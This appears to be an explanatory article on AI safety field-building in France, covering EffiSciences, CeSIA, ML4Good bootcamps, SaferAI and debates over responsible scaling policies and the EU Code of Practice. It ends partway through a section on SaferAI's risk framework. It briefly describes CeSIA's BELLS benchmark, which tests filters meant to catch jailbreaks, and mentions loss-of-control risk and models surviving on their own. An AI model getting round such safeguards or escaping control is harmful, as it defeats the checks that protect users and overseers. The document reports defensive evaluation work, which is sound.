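# AI safety field-building in France: Siméon Campos, EffiSciences and SaferAI

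## Siméon Campos's path from training students to managing AI risk

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. These harms range from a chatbot helping someone build a biological weapon to developers losing control of their own system. Field-building brings people and institutions into the field through courses, bootcamps and career advice, and people who do it well may never do AI safety research themselves.

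Working mostly in France, Siméon Campos co-founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that has trained students in AI safety since 2022. Campos then founded SaferAI, a non-profit that studies and rates how AI companies manage catastrophic risk.

The field's main centres were outside France. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, and many of the research groups concerned with catastrophic risk grew up near them. Students in either city could meet people who worked on AI safety professionally. France had few such ways into the field. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who ran EffiSciences' AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024, began teaching a course on the subject at two of the elite écoles normales supérieures in 2022, when, according to Segerie's CV, almost no European university offered anything like it. Career concerns were another barrier, and in *Introducing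 EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Segerie and Berthet (2023) hoped to make entry easier by sparing people the choice between an academic career and AI safety.

### From a start-up to the standards committees

Campos spent a year on a language-model start-up in 2021, according to the biography on Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos*, and co-founded EffiSciences the following year. Campos's early forum posts, under the username simeon_c, focus on the models themselves. In April 2022 Campos asked whether GPT-3 is a good rationalist, and that December tried to infer the direction of cause and effect from a model's internal activations. By April 2023 Campos was asking AI companies to publish their views on pausing AI progress, and from October 2023 the posts are mostly about risk management.

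In October 2022, early in this period, Campos recorded an episode of *The Inside View*, a podcast about AI, in which he made the case for field-building and for starting with students. According to the episode's chapter titles, the field was neglected and needed about 10,000 people, students change their minds more readily, and bootcamps work better than other outreach. The titles show what Campos believed but little about why, though later results could at least test the claim about bootcamps.

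Around the turn of 2023, Campos also began expert work at ISO/IEC, which writes international technical standards, and CEN-CENELEC, which writes European ones that companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The other experts came from industries such as medical devices and cars, where a maker has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it. Campos also spent several months reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, especially nuclear power. Working with these experts and reading these standards probably led Campos to risk management, since the argument Campos published in October 2023 draws on both.

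SaferAI started in 2023. According to a funding page on Manifund, a site where individual donors make grants in public, Campos ran it for some time without taking a salary from it and lived on other grants. Adam Gleave, who put much of a remaining grant budget into SaferAI through the site, thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management and standards. Gleave also worried that its inexperienced leadership was growing the organisation fast while running standards work, ratings and policy advice.

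### The quarrel over responsible scaling policies

In the autumn of 2023, a new kind of document called a responsible scaling policy was circulating among AI companies and governments. ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR, described the idea in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. In such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to deploy a model or keep building stronger ones. Anthropic had just adopted one. These policies were early examples of what are now called safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their AI models.

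Writing as simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos compared responsible scaling policies with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. Under the standard, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity. It then lists the threats, estimates each one, and changes the project until every estimate falls below the limit. After that, it keeps monitoring the risks and reports to the people who bear them. The whole procedure depends on the limit set in the first step. American reactor designs, for instance, must meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years.

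Campos argued that responsible scaling policies skipped that step and began with capabilities. ARC Evals had suggested that one danger sign would be a model that let most people with a life-sciences degree do about as well at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs do unaided. Nobody can say whether the threshold should be most of these people or a tenth of them without first deciding what chance of how many deaths is too much. Anthropic had also called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that for a catastrophe it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

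Later comments on simeon_c's forum profile repeat the same complaint in risk-management terms. AI safety people had been using "risk threshold" for two different things. Risk tolerance is the largest risk a company will accept, stated as the probability and severity of harm. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. A company can use a test score to see that it is close to its limit, but not to decide what the limit should be. The distinction also lets a company treat a test as one indicator among several and tie its safeguards to others, such as the number of would-be bioterrorists who get past its filters in a year.

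The 2023 essay had two further objections. The policies contained no systematic search for risks that nobody had thought of, though Chernobyl and Fukushima were both accidents of the unexpected kind. And ARC Evals allowed what Campos called a white knight clause, under which a company may press on past its own limits if it believes that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead. Campos doubted that any leading company would fail to see itself as the careful one. (Anthropic, he granted, had adopted only a weakened version.)

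The essay's most alarming numbers are its weakest part. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely a model at Anthropic's third level was to cause human extinction in a given year, and reports answers several times above 1%, up to 5%. The essay does not say who the respondents were or how many he asked. Anthropic has since released models under its third-level protections, starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Humanity's survival since then is little evidence against the estimates, because even a 5% annual risk would pass without incident in 19 years out of 20. Campos also proposed a better method, in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts, who would follow a published procedure.

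Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, defended responsible scaling policies but conceded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. He argued that even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduces risk, because it makes key protections urgent and makes a pause more likely if they are not ready in time. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause campaigners had no coherent policy to offer, and that good responsible scaling policies were basically a necessary first step.

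Hubinger also replied beneath Campos's essay, with some frustration. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient and thought nobody really disputed this. The main disagreement was over how the policies would affect legislation. Hubinger expected that writing them into law early would make stronger laws easier to pass later, as AI's growing economic importance created more political opportunities. Campos expected the risks to become serious very soon, so a weak first law might well be the last one that mattered. He also feared that policymakers would mistake comfortable policies for adequate ones. He therefore asked companies to drop the word "responsible", call the documents "voluntary safety commitments", and state at the top that they were not a recommendation for public policy.

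I think this is the main disagreement, and later events partly support each side. Hubinger's political opportunity did arrive, since within two years the EU had a text on frontier AI risk that went well beyond the 2023 policies. But Campos has a telling example against the idea that companies left to themselves would tighten their commitments over time. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer covered theft by insiders. Campos says it did this about ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk. Campos suspects that protection against insiders had proved too hard to build in time, which is a guess about motive, though the timing makes it reasonable.

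### The EU Code of Practice

The EU text is the Code of Practice, published in 2025, which providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Campos (2025) called it a major success in an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. Nine expert chairs led the drafting, which took about ten months, went through four drafts and included more than ten workshops with AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

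The Code's safety and security chapter includes much of what Campos had found missing in 2023. Signatories must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Until then, Campos said, companies had picked whichever risks suited them. Signatories must also write down concrete scenarios of how harm would occur, which lets outsiders challenge the limits they set, and estimate the risk that remains. A rough range is enough at first. Campos gave the example of a company telling the regulator that, with its safeguards in place, the chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people is between 1% and 10%. An executive must be accountable for each risk, and companies must report serious incidents, within two days if someone has used a model to break into critical infrastructure.

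Campos was optimistic mainly because company representatives told him that the Code ranked far above any voluntary pledge among their priorities. He thought safety loses out inside companies because other things come first, and seldom because anyone opposes it. After the voluntary White House commitments of 2023, companies set up addresses for reporting flaws in their models, but Campos recalled that someone later tested the addresses and found that almost nobody fixed the reported flaws. He still expected the most reluctant companies to do the minimum, but hoped for more from those at the top end, because the Code ties several duties to the "state of the art". Within eight to twelve months of a good new method appearing, the EU's AI Office might ask every company to use it. SaferAI works on risk modelling and risk estimation, two of the areas where Campos saw most room for such methods,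 so he was also describing a market for his own organisation's research.

Campos was open about the gaps. The first three drafts included protection for whistleblowers, but the fourth did not, probably because of pressure from companies, he thought. The public would also see less than the regulator, and perhaps none of the risk estimates.

Asked what would change by mid-2026, Campos guessed roughly that companies would have to be meeting about 75% of the commitments by then. He doubted that these would include the security requirement, which is to protect model weights from all thieves except states. His guess is hard to check because the detailed reports go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at best. Campos said in the talk that enforcement for new models had in principle begun on 2 August 2025, but under the AI Act only the companies' duties began then. The Commission's power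 to fine them started a year later, after the date of his prediction. On the regulator's side, Segerie's CV lists a role from 2026 to 2028 as an official evaluator for the AI Office on harmful manipulation, with a focus on risk modelling. Campos hoped the Code would create this kind of work, but the role is not evidence that companies comply.

Campos has since become less enthusiastic about the Code. In a later forum comment, he called it flawed because responsible scaling policies had made a confused notion the standard, which policy discussions could not then fix. He had warned of something similar in 2023.

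### After SaferAI

Campos appears to have stopped running SaferAI between August 2025 and September 2026. In April 2025, SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025), a speaker's biography from a Singapore conference on AI, listed him as founder and chief executive, and in the August talk he still spoke of running the organisation. The OECD's current biography, *Siméon Campos*, lists him as founder and board member. By September 2026, his forum profile described his work as building symbolic world-models for "inference-time safety". A symbolic world-model is an explicit description of how some part of the world behaves, which people or programs can inspect. Inference-time safety means checking an AI system while it runs instead of relying on its training.

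Henry Papadatos is the most senior manager named in public biographies. The OECD's *Henry Papadatos* lists him as managing director and credits him with leading the work on SaferAI's ratings. But the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* shows that he already held that title while Campos was executive director, so the title alone does not establish that he has taken over the top post.

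In the same forum profile, Campos describes himself as the creator of ML4Good, short for "Machine Learning for Good", a short residential AI safety bootcamp that began at EffiSciences in 2022. In his CV, Segerie also calls himself its founder, as well as its curriculum designer, and says he personally led the first bootcamps in France. In a funding application on Manifund, the team behind EffiSciences' AI safety work refers to "our ML4Good bootcamps". These accounts could all be true if Campos helped to launch the project and Segerie built the course. Segerie is more specific about who did what, but each man is describing his own career, and neither mentions the other.

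## EffiSciences' courses and events in French universities

EffiSciences started in January 2022 to turn scientific research towards the most serious problems of the century. By June 2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers, and worked on biological risks and climate change as well as AI safety. That month its AI safety unit published a review of its first year. Most of the evidence on the university programmes comes from this review, in which Dana and colleagues judged their own work and were fairly blunt about what had failed.

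The unit wanted to reach talented students who had never heard the case for worrying about AI. It also wanted to make AI safety respectable in French academia. Professors could already easily teach AI ethics and find support for research on it, and the unit thought the most scientifically grounded parts of AI safety could earn the same standing.

The unit called its plan ExTRA, for exposure, technical upskilling, research and alignment. Students would hear about the risks in a talk or a course, learn to build and study AI models, and then move into research. In the first year, the unit worked mostly on the first two steps. It intended to leave the last steps, especially the promotion of concrete governance measures, to other organisations.

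### Courses, hackathons and talks

The most prestigious programme was Segerie's course, the Turing Seminar, which students could take for credit at the two écoles normales supérieures (ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay) and in the MVA, France's leading master's degree in AI. It had ten two-hour sessions and about a thousand slides. Segerie began with what current AI systems could do, then covered how they might cause a catastrophe, and finished with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Forty students attended the first three courses. Five of them wanted to build their skills afterwards, and two were going to teach the course the following year. Dana and colleagues suggested that anyone with a teacher available could start setting up such a course by sending a couple of emails.

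Dana and colleagues concluded that the seminar was not a very efficient way to draw people into the field, but they valued it for giving the unit credibility with the universities and showing that interpretability was mature enough to teach. The course has lasted, and Segerie still lists it among his teaching.

The unit also ran a one-day, less technical version of the seminar. Three of these training days reached 45 students, and food cost about €100 a day. The organisers were optimistic about the format, partly because it helped them choose people for the ML4Good bootcamps.

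EffiSciences ran two hackathons of its own. In October 2022, about 150 students met to work on the technical problem of keeping a model reliable on data unlike its training data. The second hackathon, with the Collège de France, ran remotely for two months as part of a course assignment. The two events cost about €12,000 and led three people to become highly involved, or about €4,000 per person. Dana and colleagues thought they could have used the time and money far better. If they did it again, they would hold a "thinkathon", where students would think hard about the risks instead of programming.

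Hackathons were much cheaper to host. EffiSciences hosted them for Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety research competitions, and only had to book a room. Students who already knew the subject could try research over two days. EffiSciences teams won three prizes in four events, though by June 2023 nobody had finished and published a proposal.

Talks reached the most students, about 250, but only around ten were still in contact. The organisers attributed the low retention to the lack of quick feedback and concluded that students need one-to-one contact before they get involved. They were happier with their talks for researchers, which featured speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, brought senior academics together and led to collaborations.

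The clearest failure was the Lovelace programme, which began in November 2022 with four self-study groups of five students, most of whom had already been to an ML4Good bootcamp. Weekly discussions were meant to keep everyone working on an AI safety project, so that they would need less mentoring. But the groups that met remotely struggled to find times and soon stopped meeting. Some students ran out of time or motivation once they were on their own. They could ask for help but did not. Dana and colleagues would now set a minimum amount of work each week, encourage weekly meetings and provide a mentor at least every three weeks. They had more success with Friday meetings at ENS Ulm, which combined a talk, a discussion and time to work side by side. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 a week in two months.

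EffiSciences meant its programmes to feed one another. A student who first heard of AI risk at a talk might only commit at a bootcamp months later, and without the talks, the bootcamps might have had fewer good applicants. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the programmes by how many committed people came out of each, though ML4Good does best by far on that measure, with 16 of its 36 participants highly involved.

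### The estimate of 23 full-time equivalents

Dana and colleagues compared the programmes using the "counterfactual full-time equivalent", their estimate of how much full-time AI safety work people would do in the following months that they would not have done without EffiSciences. A student who would spend half the week on AI safety, and would otherwise have spent none, counts as 0.5. In total, the organisers counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work came to 23 full-time equivalents. The two French bootcamps accounted for 7.4 of these.

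The 23 "highly engaged" people included some who qualified by studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach a course, rather than by having a job in the field. The forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field had about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022. If all 23 had been professional researchers, they would have increased that number by almost 6% in a year, a very surprising result for a unit made up largely of volunteers.

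The total also includes the unit's own founders and volunteers. Dana and colleagues explain in a footnote that creating the unit led its founders to do AI safety work they would not have done otherwise. Counting them is fair when judging whether EffiSciences was worth starting, but misleading when estimating what a course or hackathon will yield. The review's summary gives a more modest figure of 30 students, out of 700 reached, who were already steering their careers towards AI safety research or field-building.

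The word "counterfactual" is harder to justify. The organisers had no comparison group, so they could only guess what the 43 people would have done without EffiSciences. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the period, and probably got many students interested in AI risk by itself. Following up the applicants whom the bootcamps turned away would have been an easy check. In one place the review describes the figure of 23 as the time these people spend working, without subtracting what they would have done anyway.

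The estimate also extends only months ahead, though many of the people counted were students who might be years from a job. There is a little evidence that some people stayed in the field, but it comes from organisers, who are the most likely to stay. Of the eight people the review names as authors or helpers, at least four were later involved with CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which grew out of the unit in 2024.

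The figure of 23 would be higher if it included the bootcamps that EffiSciences helped others run in Switzerland and the effects of the reputation that the seminar earned. Even so, it is probably too high as a count of new AI safety workers, and nothing in the review shows by how much.

### A few exceptional students or a wide public

Dana and colleagues advised other field-builders to focus on very few people. They expected most of the impact to come from students who stood out from the start as exceptionally bright or motivated, because the field offered so few internships and PhD positions that only very able and determined people would get one.

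Many top students on the Turing Seminar wanted an internship in France but could not find one in AI safety, which is partly why the course drew so few of them into the field. Programmes abroad, such as SERI MATS, which pairs trainees with AI safety researchers, had too few places for everyone EffiSciences trained.

The organisers told field-builders to create their own openings. By June 2023 EffiSciences had one research intern, planned to offer more internships, and was looking into starting an AI safety laboratory at a Paris university. The organisers also urged field-builders to keep improving their technical skills, because people listen more to those who have them. They recommended giving newcomers a small research project soon after an event. They thought getting people started mattered at least as much as teaching them, since students often do not realise they could do meaningful work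 within two years.

The advice to pick exceptional people conflicts with the unit's own measure of success, because the brightest and most motivated students are also the most likely to find the field without help. A programme that selects them will have alumni with impressive careers, but it may have caused few of those careers.

The advice also assumes that the field's main shortage is research places. In its launch post, CeSIA argued that technical solutions will stall if policymakers and the public do not understand the risks. It had worked with nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, which assumes that every view came from a different person in France. ML4Good has also broadened its intake and now runs a governance track alongside its technical one.

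There is a case for each approach, because a laboratory needs a few strong researchers and a government is more likely to act on a risk that voters have heard of. The evidence for broad outreach is thinner, since a view count doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind, while EffiSciences at least tried to count what became of its students.

### CeSIA and the move into policy

CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) began in March 2024, with Segerie as executive director and Campos as an adviser. It treats the unit's courses and bootcamps as its own early history. By the end of 2024 it had eight employees and three freelancers, and most of the money for them came from philanthropic funders such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

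CeSIA continued to teach courses at ENS Ulm and in the MVA, which it called the only accredited ones in France on the safety of general-purpose AI, and was turning them into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. In October 2024, a free two-hour tutorial that CeSIA offered to young researchers at Sorbonne Université filled up in advance.

CeSIA also did research. Its benchmark, BELLS, tests the safeguards around a language model instead of the model itself. These safeguards are filters meant to catch, for example, "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Every safeguard tested detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set. CeSIA was open about using such results to persuade, and it prefers demonstrable failures to theoretical arguments when it presents AI risks to officials.

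The biggest change was in policy, which the unit had meant to leave largely to others. CeSIA held round tables with the OECD, the French AI company Mistral and the French data-protection and cybersecurity agencies. It contributed to the EU Code of Practice and advised the government on a national laboratory for evaluating AI. The organisers of the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025 received a report beforehand on an expert consultation, and the report cited CeSIA's contribution 11 times. This shows that a small group can get a hearing in Paris fairly quickly, though it is much harder to tell whether CeSIA changed any decision.

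Its public campaigns have grown since then. In September 2025 Segerie launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The call launched with more than 200 prominent signatories, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, according to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). Two months later the Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed CeSIA among the institutions behind a plan, written with Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, for several countries to develop advanced AI together.

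CeSIA has also pressed the European Commission to enforce the AI Act. The Commission postponed the rules for AI in sensitive areas such as policing and justice from August 2026 to December 2027, blaming the late arrival of technical standards, the kind of document Campos had worked on. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* objected that the Act already let the Commission issue temporary specifications to avoid such a delay. In July 2026, CeSIA, six other European organisations, Bengio and Russell wrote to the Commission's president. The Commission's power to fine companies was due to begin the next month, and CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* asked whether the Commission would use it.

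That November, CeSIA again raised doubts about voluntary promises when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on the most advanced AI models. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten AI companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power.

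CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues for an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that could check whether countries and companies respect common red lines. CeSIA had a point, since Campos had found the same gap in the companies' own policies three years earlier, and the red lines campaign's deadline was less than two months away.

### EffiSciences after the split

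EffiSciences itself continued to work on biological risks. It teaches a yearly seminar on them at the École normale supérieure, and in March 2025 it ran a five-day biosecurity bootcamp in the ML4Good format, with 14 participants from eight countries. By that October it had prepared material for further bootcamps in Latin America, Britain and French-speaking Africa in 2026.

EffiSciences' report to its donors shows how unreliable such career counts can be. The first version said that 11 participants had finished a project and that three had already changed direction in their studies or work. A correction cut these figures to nine and two. EffiSciences also estimated that the bootcamp had set five to ten people on a path into biosecurity, at €200 to €400 each. But the bootcamp cost €6,000, which comes to €600 to €1,200 each for five to ten people. Even if all 14 participants had changed course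 because of it, the cost would be about €430 each, still above the estimate. Nine of the 14 also came through the effective altruism community, which already treats pandemics as a priority, so some of them might well have gone into biosecurity anyway.

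## The ML4Good bootcamp and its spread to other countries

EffiSciences modelled its biosecurity camp on ML4Good, which Dana and colleagues considered their best programme. ML4Good has since become a separate organisation, with camps on several continents.

### Ten days in a country house

For each of the early camps, EffiSciences rented a countryside lodge for ten days and brought together two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees. The camps were free. In a French flyer, *ML for Good*, EffiSciences asked for strong motivation, a little programming experience and at least a year of higher education that included mathematics. It encouraged people unsure about their programming to apply anyway.

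After a welcome barbecue, the trainees spent about seven hours a day on technical work. On the first day they used PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks, to write an image-recognition network. On the second day they wrote the algorithms that adjust a network during training and learned how to fool a network with doctored inputs.

The third day covered the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models. A transformer splits text into small pieces, calculates how much each earlier piece matters to the current one, and uses the result to predict what comes next. Trainees coded GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI transformer, from scratch. They then experimented on language models, studied reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error) and tried ways of looking inside a model.

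In the evenings, machine-learning researchers presented their work and the teachers summarised AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI risk. Trainees spent the last three days reading AI safety papers, debating research agendas and starting a small project. They had about a day and a half for the project, which let them try research but left little time to produce any.

Most of the technical material came from MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and Lightcone Infrastructure announced the first one in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, which offered about 20 people three weeks of teaching in January 2022. The course was for people who already programmed well, and 28 took part. According to Redwood's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, they programmed in pairs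 for about eight hours a day, on top of lectures and reading. Redwood also found staff through MLAB, hiring three of the participants and three of the teaching assistants.

EffiSciences said it had compressed MLAB's three-week technical programme into ten days. Dana and colleagues thought most of a camp's impact came from getting people started in AI safety, and less from teaching them a lot of machine learning. Study groups and hackathons could continue the teaching afterwards. This follow-up was the weak point of the plan, because the Lovelace study groups, filled mostly with ML4Good alumni, soon fell apart.

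One participant in a later camp had been unsure about going into AI safety, and learned there that it was possible to start without a master's degree or a PhD (*Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, 2025). This account gives some support to the idea that people mainly need a push.

### What a new AI safety worker cost

The two French camps had 36 participants and cost about €900 per participant, or €32,400 in total. Sixteen participants were highly involved in AI safety afterwards, at a cost of about €2,000 per person, half that of the unit's hackathons. The organisers roughly estimated that the camps would lead to 7.4 full-time equivalents of extra AI safety work, at about €4,400 each. If the camps caused only half of that extra work, the cost doubles to about €8,800.

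Dana and colleagues don't say what the €900 covers. For a camp of 18 people it comes to about €16,000, which had to pay for a house and ten days of meals. That leaves little for wages, though the organisers mention a lot of work before and during each camp. Volunteers, or employees whose salaries EffiSciences already paid, probably did much of this work.

Later budgets were higher. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told Gergő Gaspar in 2025 that a camp cost €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of about 20 participants. Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue. Costs had ranged from €22,000 to about €40,000 per camp.

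At least one locally organised camp had a larger budget than that. According to *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024*, the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave €53,000 for one ten-day camp. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* (2024) lists 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook. If the organisers spent the whole grant, the camp cost €2,120 per participant.

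Nobody has published full-time equivalents for these later camps. But the French results can be combined with the later costs to show how much the answer depends on paying the staff:

| Cost per participant | Cost per full-time equivalent, on the organisers' estimate | If the camps caused half as much extra work |
|---|---|---|
| €900 (French camps) | €4,400 | €8,800 |
| €1,500 (average in 2025) | €7,300 | €14,600 |
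| €2,120 (Germany, 2024) | €10,300 | €20,600 |

At the German cost, each highly involved person would have cost about €4,800, which would erase the advantage over the hackathons unless the hackathon figure also leaves out staff time. Even €20,600 is cheap if someone goes on to work on AI safety for ten years, but expensive if they lose interest after a term.

### How other groups copied the camp

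The first copy of the bootcamp was in Switzerland. Lausanne AI Alignment, a student group that grew out of the first French camp, ran its own in February 2023 and planned another for September. Open Philanthropy gave the group $21,092 for a ten-day camp.

A camp in Germany followed that summer. ML4Good advertised it as seven days of machine learning and three of AI safety reading and projects, almost the same split as in France. EffiSciences helped the three German organisers and offered to help anyone else who wanted to run a camp, with teachers, a programme, logistical advice and notebooks (files that combine explanations with programming exercises).

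Local groups had to find a venue, people to run the camp and suitable applicants. Several also raised their own money. In Britain, Dandelion Labs received £82,300 from Open Philanthropy for two camps. ML4Good ran its July 2024 camp in Brazil with a local partner, the Condor Initiative, and worked with AI Safety Colombia on a camp in Colombia in April 2025.

In 2023, Dana and colleagues named Italy and India as good places for a camp, because people there were already interested in AI safety but might have no good way of finding the most promising newcomers. By spring 2025, ML4Good listed Italy, but not India, among the countries it had reached.

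The September 2025 camp in Singapore shows how the work was divided by then: a member of the Singapore AI Safety Hub coordinated it, a colleague lent a venue for a day, and the course followed CeSIA's *AI Safety Atlas*. Fourteen people attended from seven countries and territories, ranging from Indonesia to Japan. Participants spent much of the final project time planning how to keep one another on track after the camp, something the Lovelace groups had failed to do.

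For spring 2026, ML4Good announced camps in South Africa and Canada as well as Europe. The listing *Spring '26 bootcamps* names AI Safety South Africa as a local partner.

ML4Good can easily send its notebooks abroad, but it has more difficulty supplying experienced teachers. Oliveira said that two experienced teaching assistants could manage 20 participants, but two new ones would struggle. ML4Good therefore sometimes pairs its main teacher with a second one who is learning to lead a camp. Oliveira also found it hard to reach motivated people outside the existing AI safety community. Local partners may help, though one partner, AI Safety Colombia, presumably starts with people who already care about AI safety.

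### A permanent organisation

ML4Good originally organised one camp at a time. By 2025 it had two full-time employees, hired its teachers as contractors and planned 12 camps for the year. Oliveira thought the earlier camps had probably cost more each, because the organisers had no established routines.

ML4Good had become selective, with a typical camp drawing 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places. It added 15-minute interviews with around 40 of the applicants because they could use language models to fake motivation in writing. The interviewers cared more about a candidate's plans than about technical background. They also wanted more people with work experience, partly because the board expected powerful AI soon and wanted alumni who could contribute right away.

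The technical course changed too. In 2025 ML4Good participants still wrote GPT-2 from scratch, but they also trained a model on human feedback, the method companies use to make chatbots helpful. They discussed risk models, tests of dangerous capabilities and regulation. The project now took two and a half days, and participants got individual career advice.

The first governance camp was scheduled for 17 to 27 July 2025 in France, with Segerie as one of the instructors. It required no technical knowledge. About 40% of its curriculum came from the technical camp, and the rest included the history of the EU AI Act and workshops on explaining AI risk to lawmakers and the public.

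In 2026 the camps lasted eight days and had a technical track and a governance and strategy track. For the autumn, ML4Good (2026) advertised one technical camp in Britain and one in France, two governance camps in France, and a possible camp in East Asia. Applicants were expected to have already taken a first step, such as a course or extensive reading.

Because of this requirement, the original cost calculation is a poor guide to the present camps, which no longer look for complete newcomers. *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* is by a software engineer who attended the British camp in September 2024, after following AI safety as a hobby for about two years and taking a course on it. A camp can still turn a hobby into a career, but people with this background are more likely than newcomers to enter the field without one. It is therefore reasonable to halve the counterfactual share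 for the newer camps, and even the halved figure may be too high.

### Who pays for it

ML4Good's legal entity appears to be an English company. According to CorpSignals' *Ml4good Ltd*, the company was formed on 6 November 2024, has one director and is limited by guarantee, a form British non-profits often use because it has no shareholders.

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder on record. Its *ML4Good* (2025) announced a grant of £114,504 in January 2025. Good Ventures lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years, or about £355,000 a year, which is enough to pay for 12 camps a year at Oliveira's average cost. This funding allows the camps to be free and grow quickly, but they would be in trouble if Open Philanthropy stopped funding them.

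In his CV, Segerie also describes ML4Good as "EU Commission-funded", but he does not specify the amount, the share of costs covered, the funding programme or the camps funded. ML4Good's announcements for its 2026 camps mention the Commission only as an employer of its alumni. Public funding would matter to anyone hoping to copy the camp without a philanthropist.

### What became of the participants

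ML4Good doesn't appear to publish a total number of alumni. CeSIA counted about a dozen repeats of the camp in its launch post, and Segerie's 2026 CV lists more than 20. At about 20 people per camp, that would be more than 400 participants.

Segerie also writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. CeSIA's funding application on Manifund gave a much lower figure of more than 30 people steered towards such careers in the first two years. If 400 participants had become highly involved at the same rate as those at the first two French camps, the total would be about 180, and being highly involved is a looser standard than having a career in the field. Segerie's claim could still be true if later camps did better or CeSIA's courses contributed many people, but he gives no data for it.

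The CV also reports that 98% of participants would recommend the camp. This is good evidence that people enjoyed it and found it useful, but little evidence about their careers.

ML4Good prefers to describe its alumni's careers by naming employers, including the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and the Future of Life Institute. Segerie adds Mistral and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. The list also includes CeSIA and SaferAI, which the camp's own founders set up. These examples show that some participants got serious jobs, but they don't give a placement rate, which would require the number of people who attended and the number who found such work. They also don't show how many alumni worked at each organisation.

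ML4Good probably has better information. It asks participants to commit to answering surveys after the camp so it can measure its impact, but it doesn't seem to have published the results.

MATS, the research training programme formerly called SERI MATS, shows what such a publication could look like. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. People with good news may have been more likely to answer, but readers can see how many alumni did not. MATS also reported that three alumni were working on AI capabilities, which a list of success stories would leave out.

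ML4Good could also follow up with the applicants it turns away, which EffiSciences never did. The 20 or so people each camp rejects after an interview would make a good comparison group. The accepted applicants would still be somewhat stronger on average, so the difference between the groups would probably overstate the camp's effect.

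## SaferAI's ratings of AI companies

SaferAI, Campos's second organisation, published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025, which it updated in March 2026. No company has scored as high as 50%. The ratings are based on a risk-management procedure that Campos, Papadatos and four co-authors borrowed largely from nuclear power and aviation.

### From a risk tolerance to a pause

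In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start with risk tolerance, which they would like companies to state as probability multiplied by severity, per year. Because many harms are hard to quantify, they accept for now a described scenario with a probability attached, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would rather have regulators set the tolerance than companies. The American aviation regulator, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

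The company then models how harm could occur, breaking each path to a disaster into steps and estimating how likely each step is. Nuclear engineers do this in both directions, working forward from a first fault and backward from a final failure. For AI, a panel of experts might decide which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. From a test made of such tasks, the AI company could learn something about real-world danger that it can't learn from an ordinary benchmark score.

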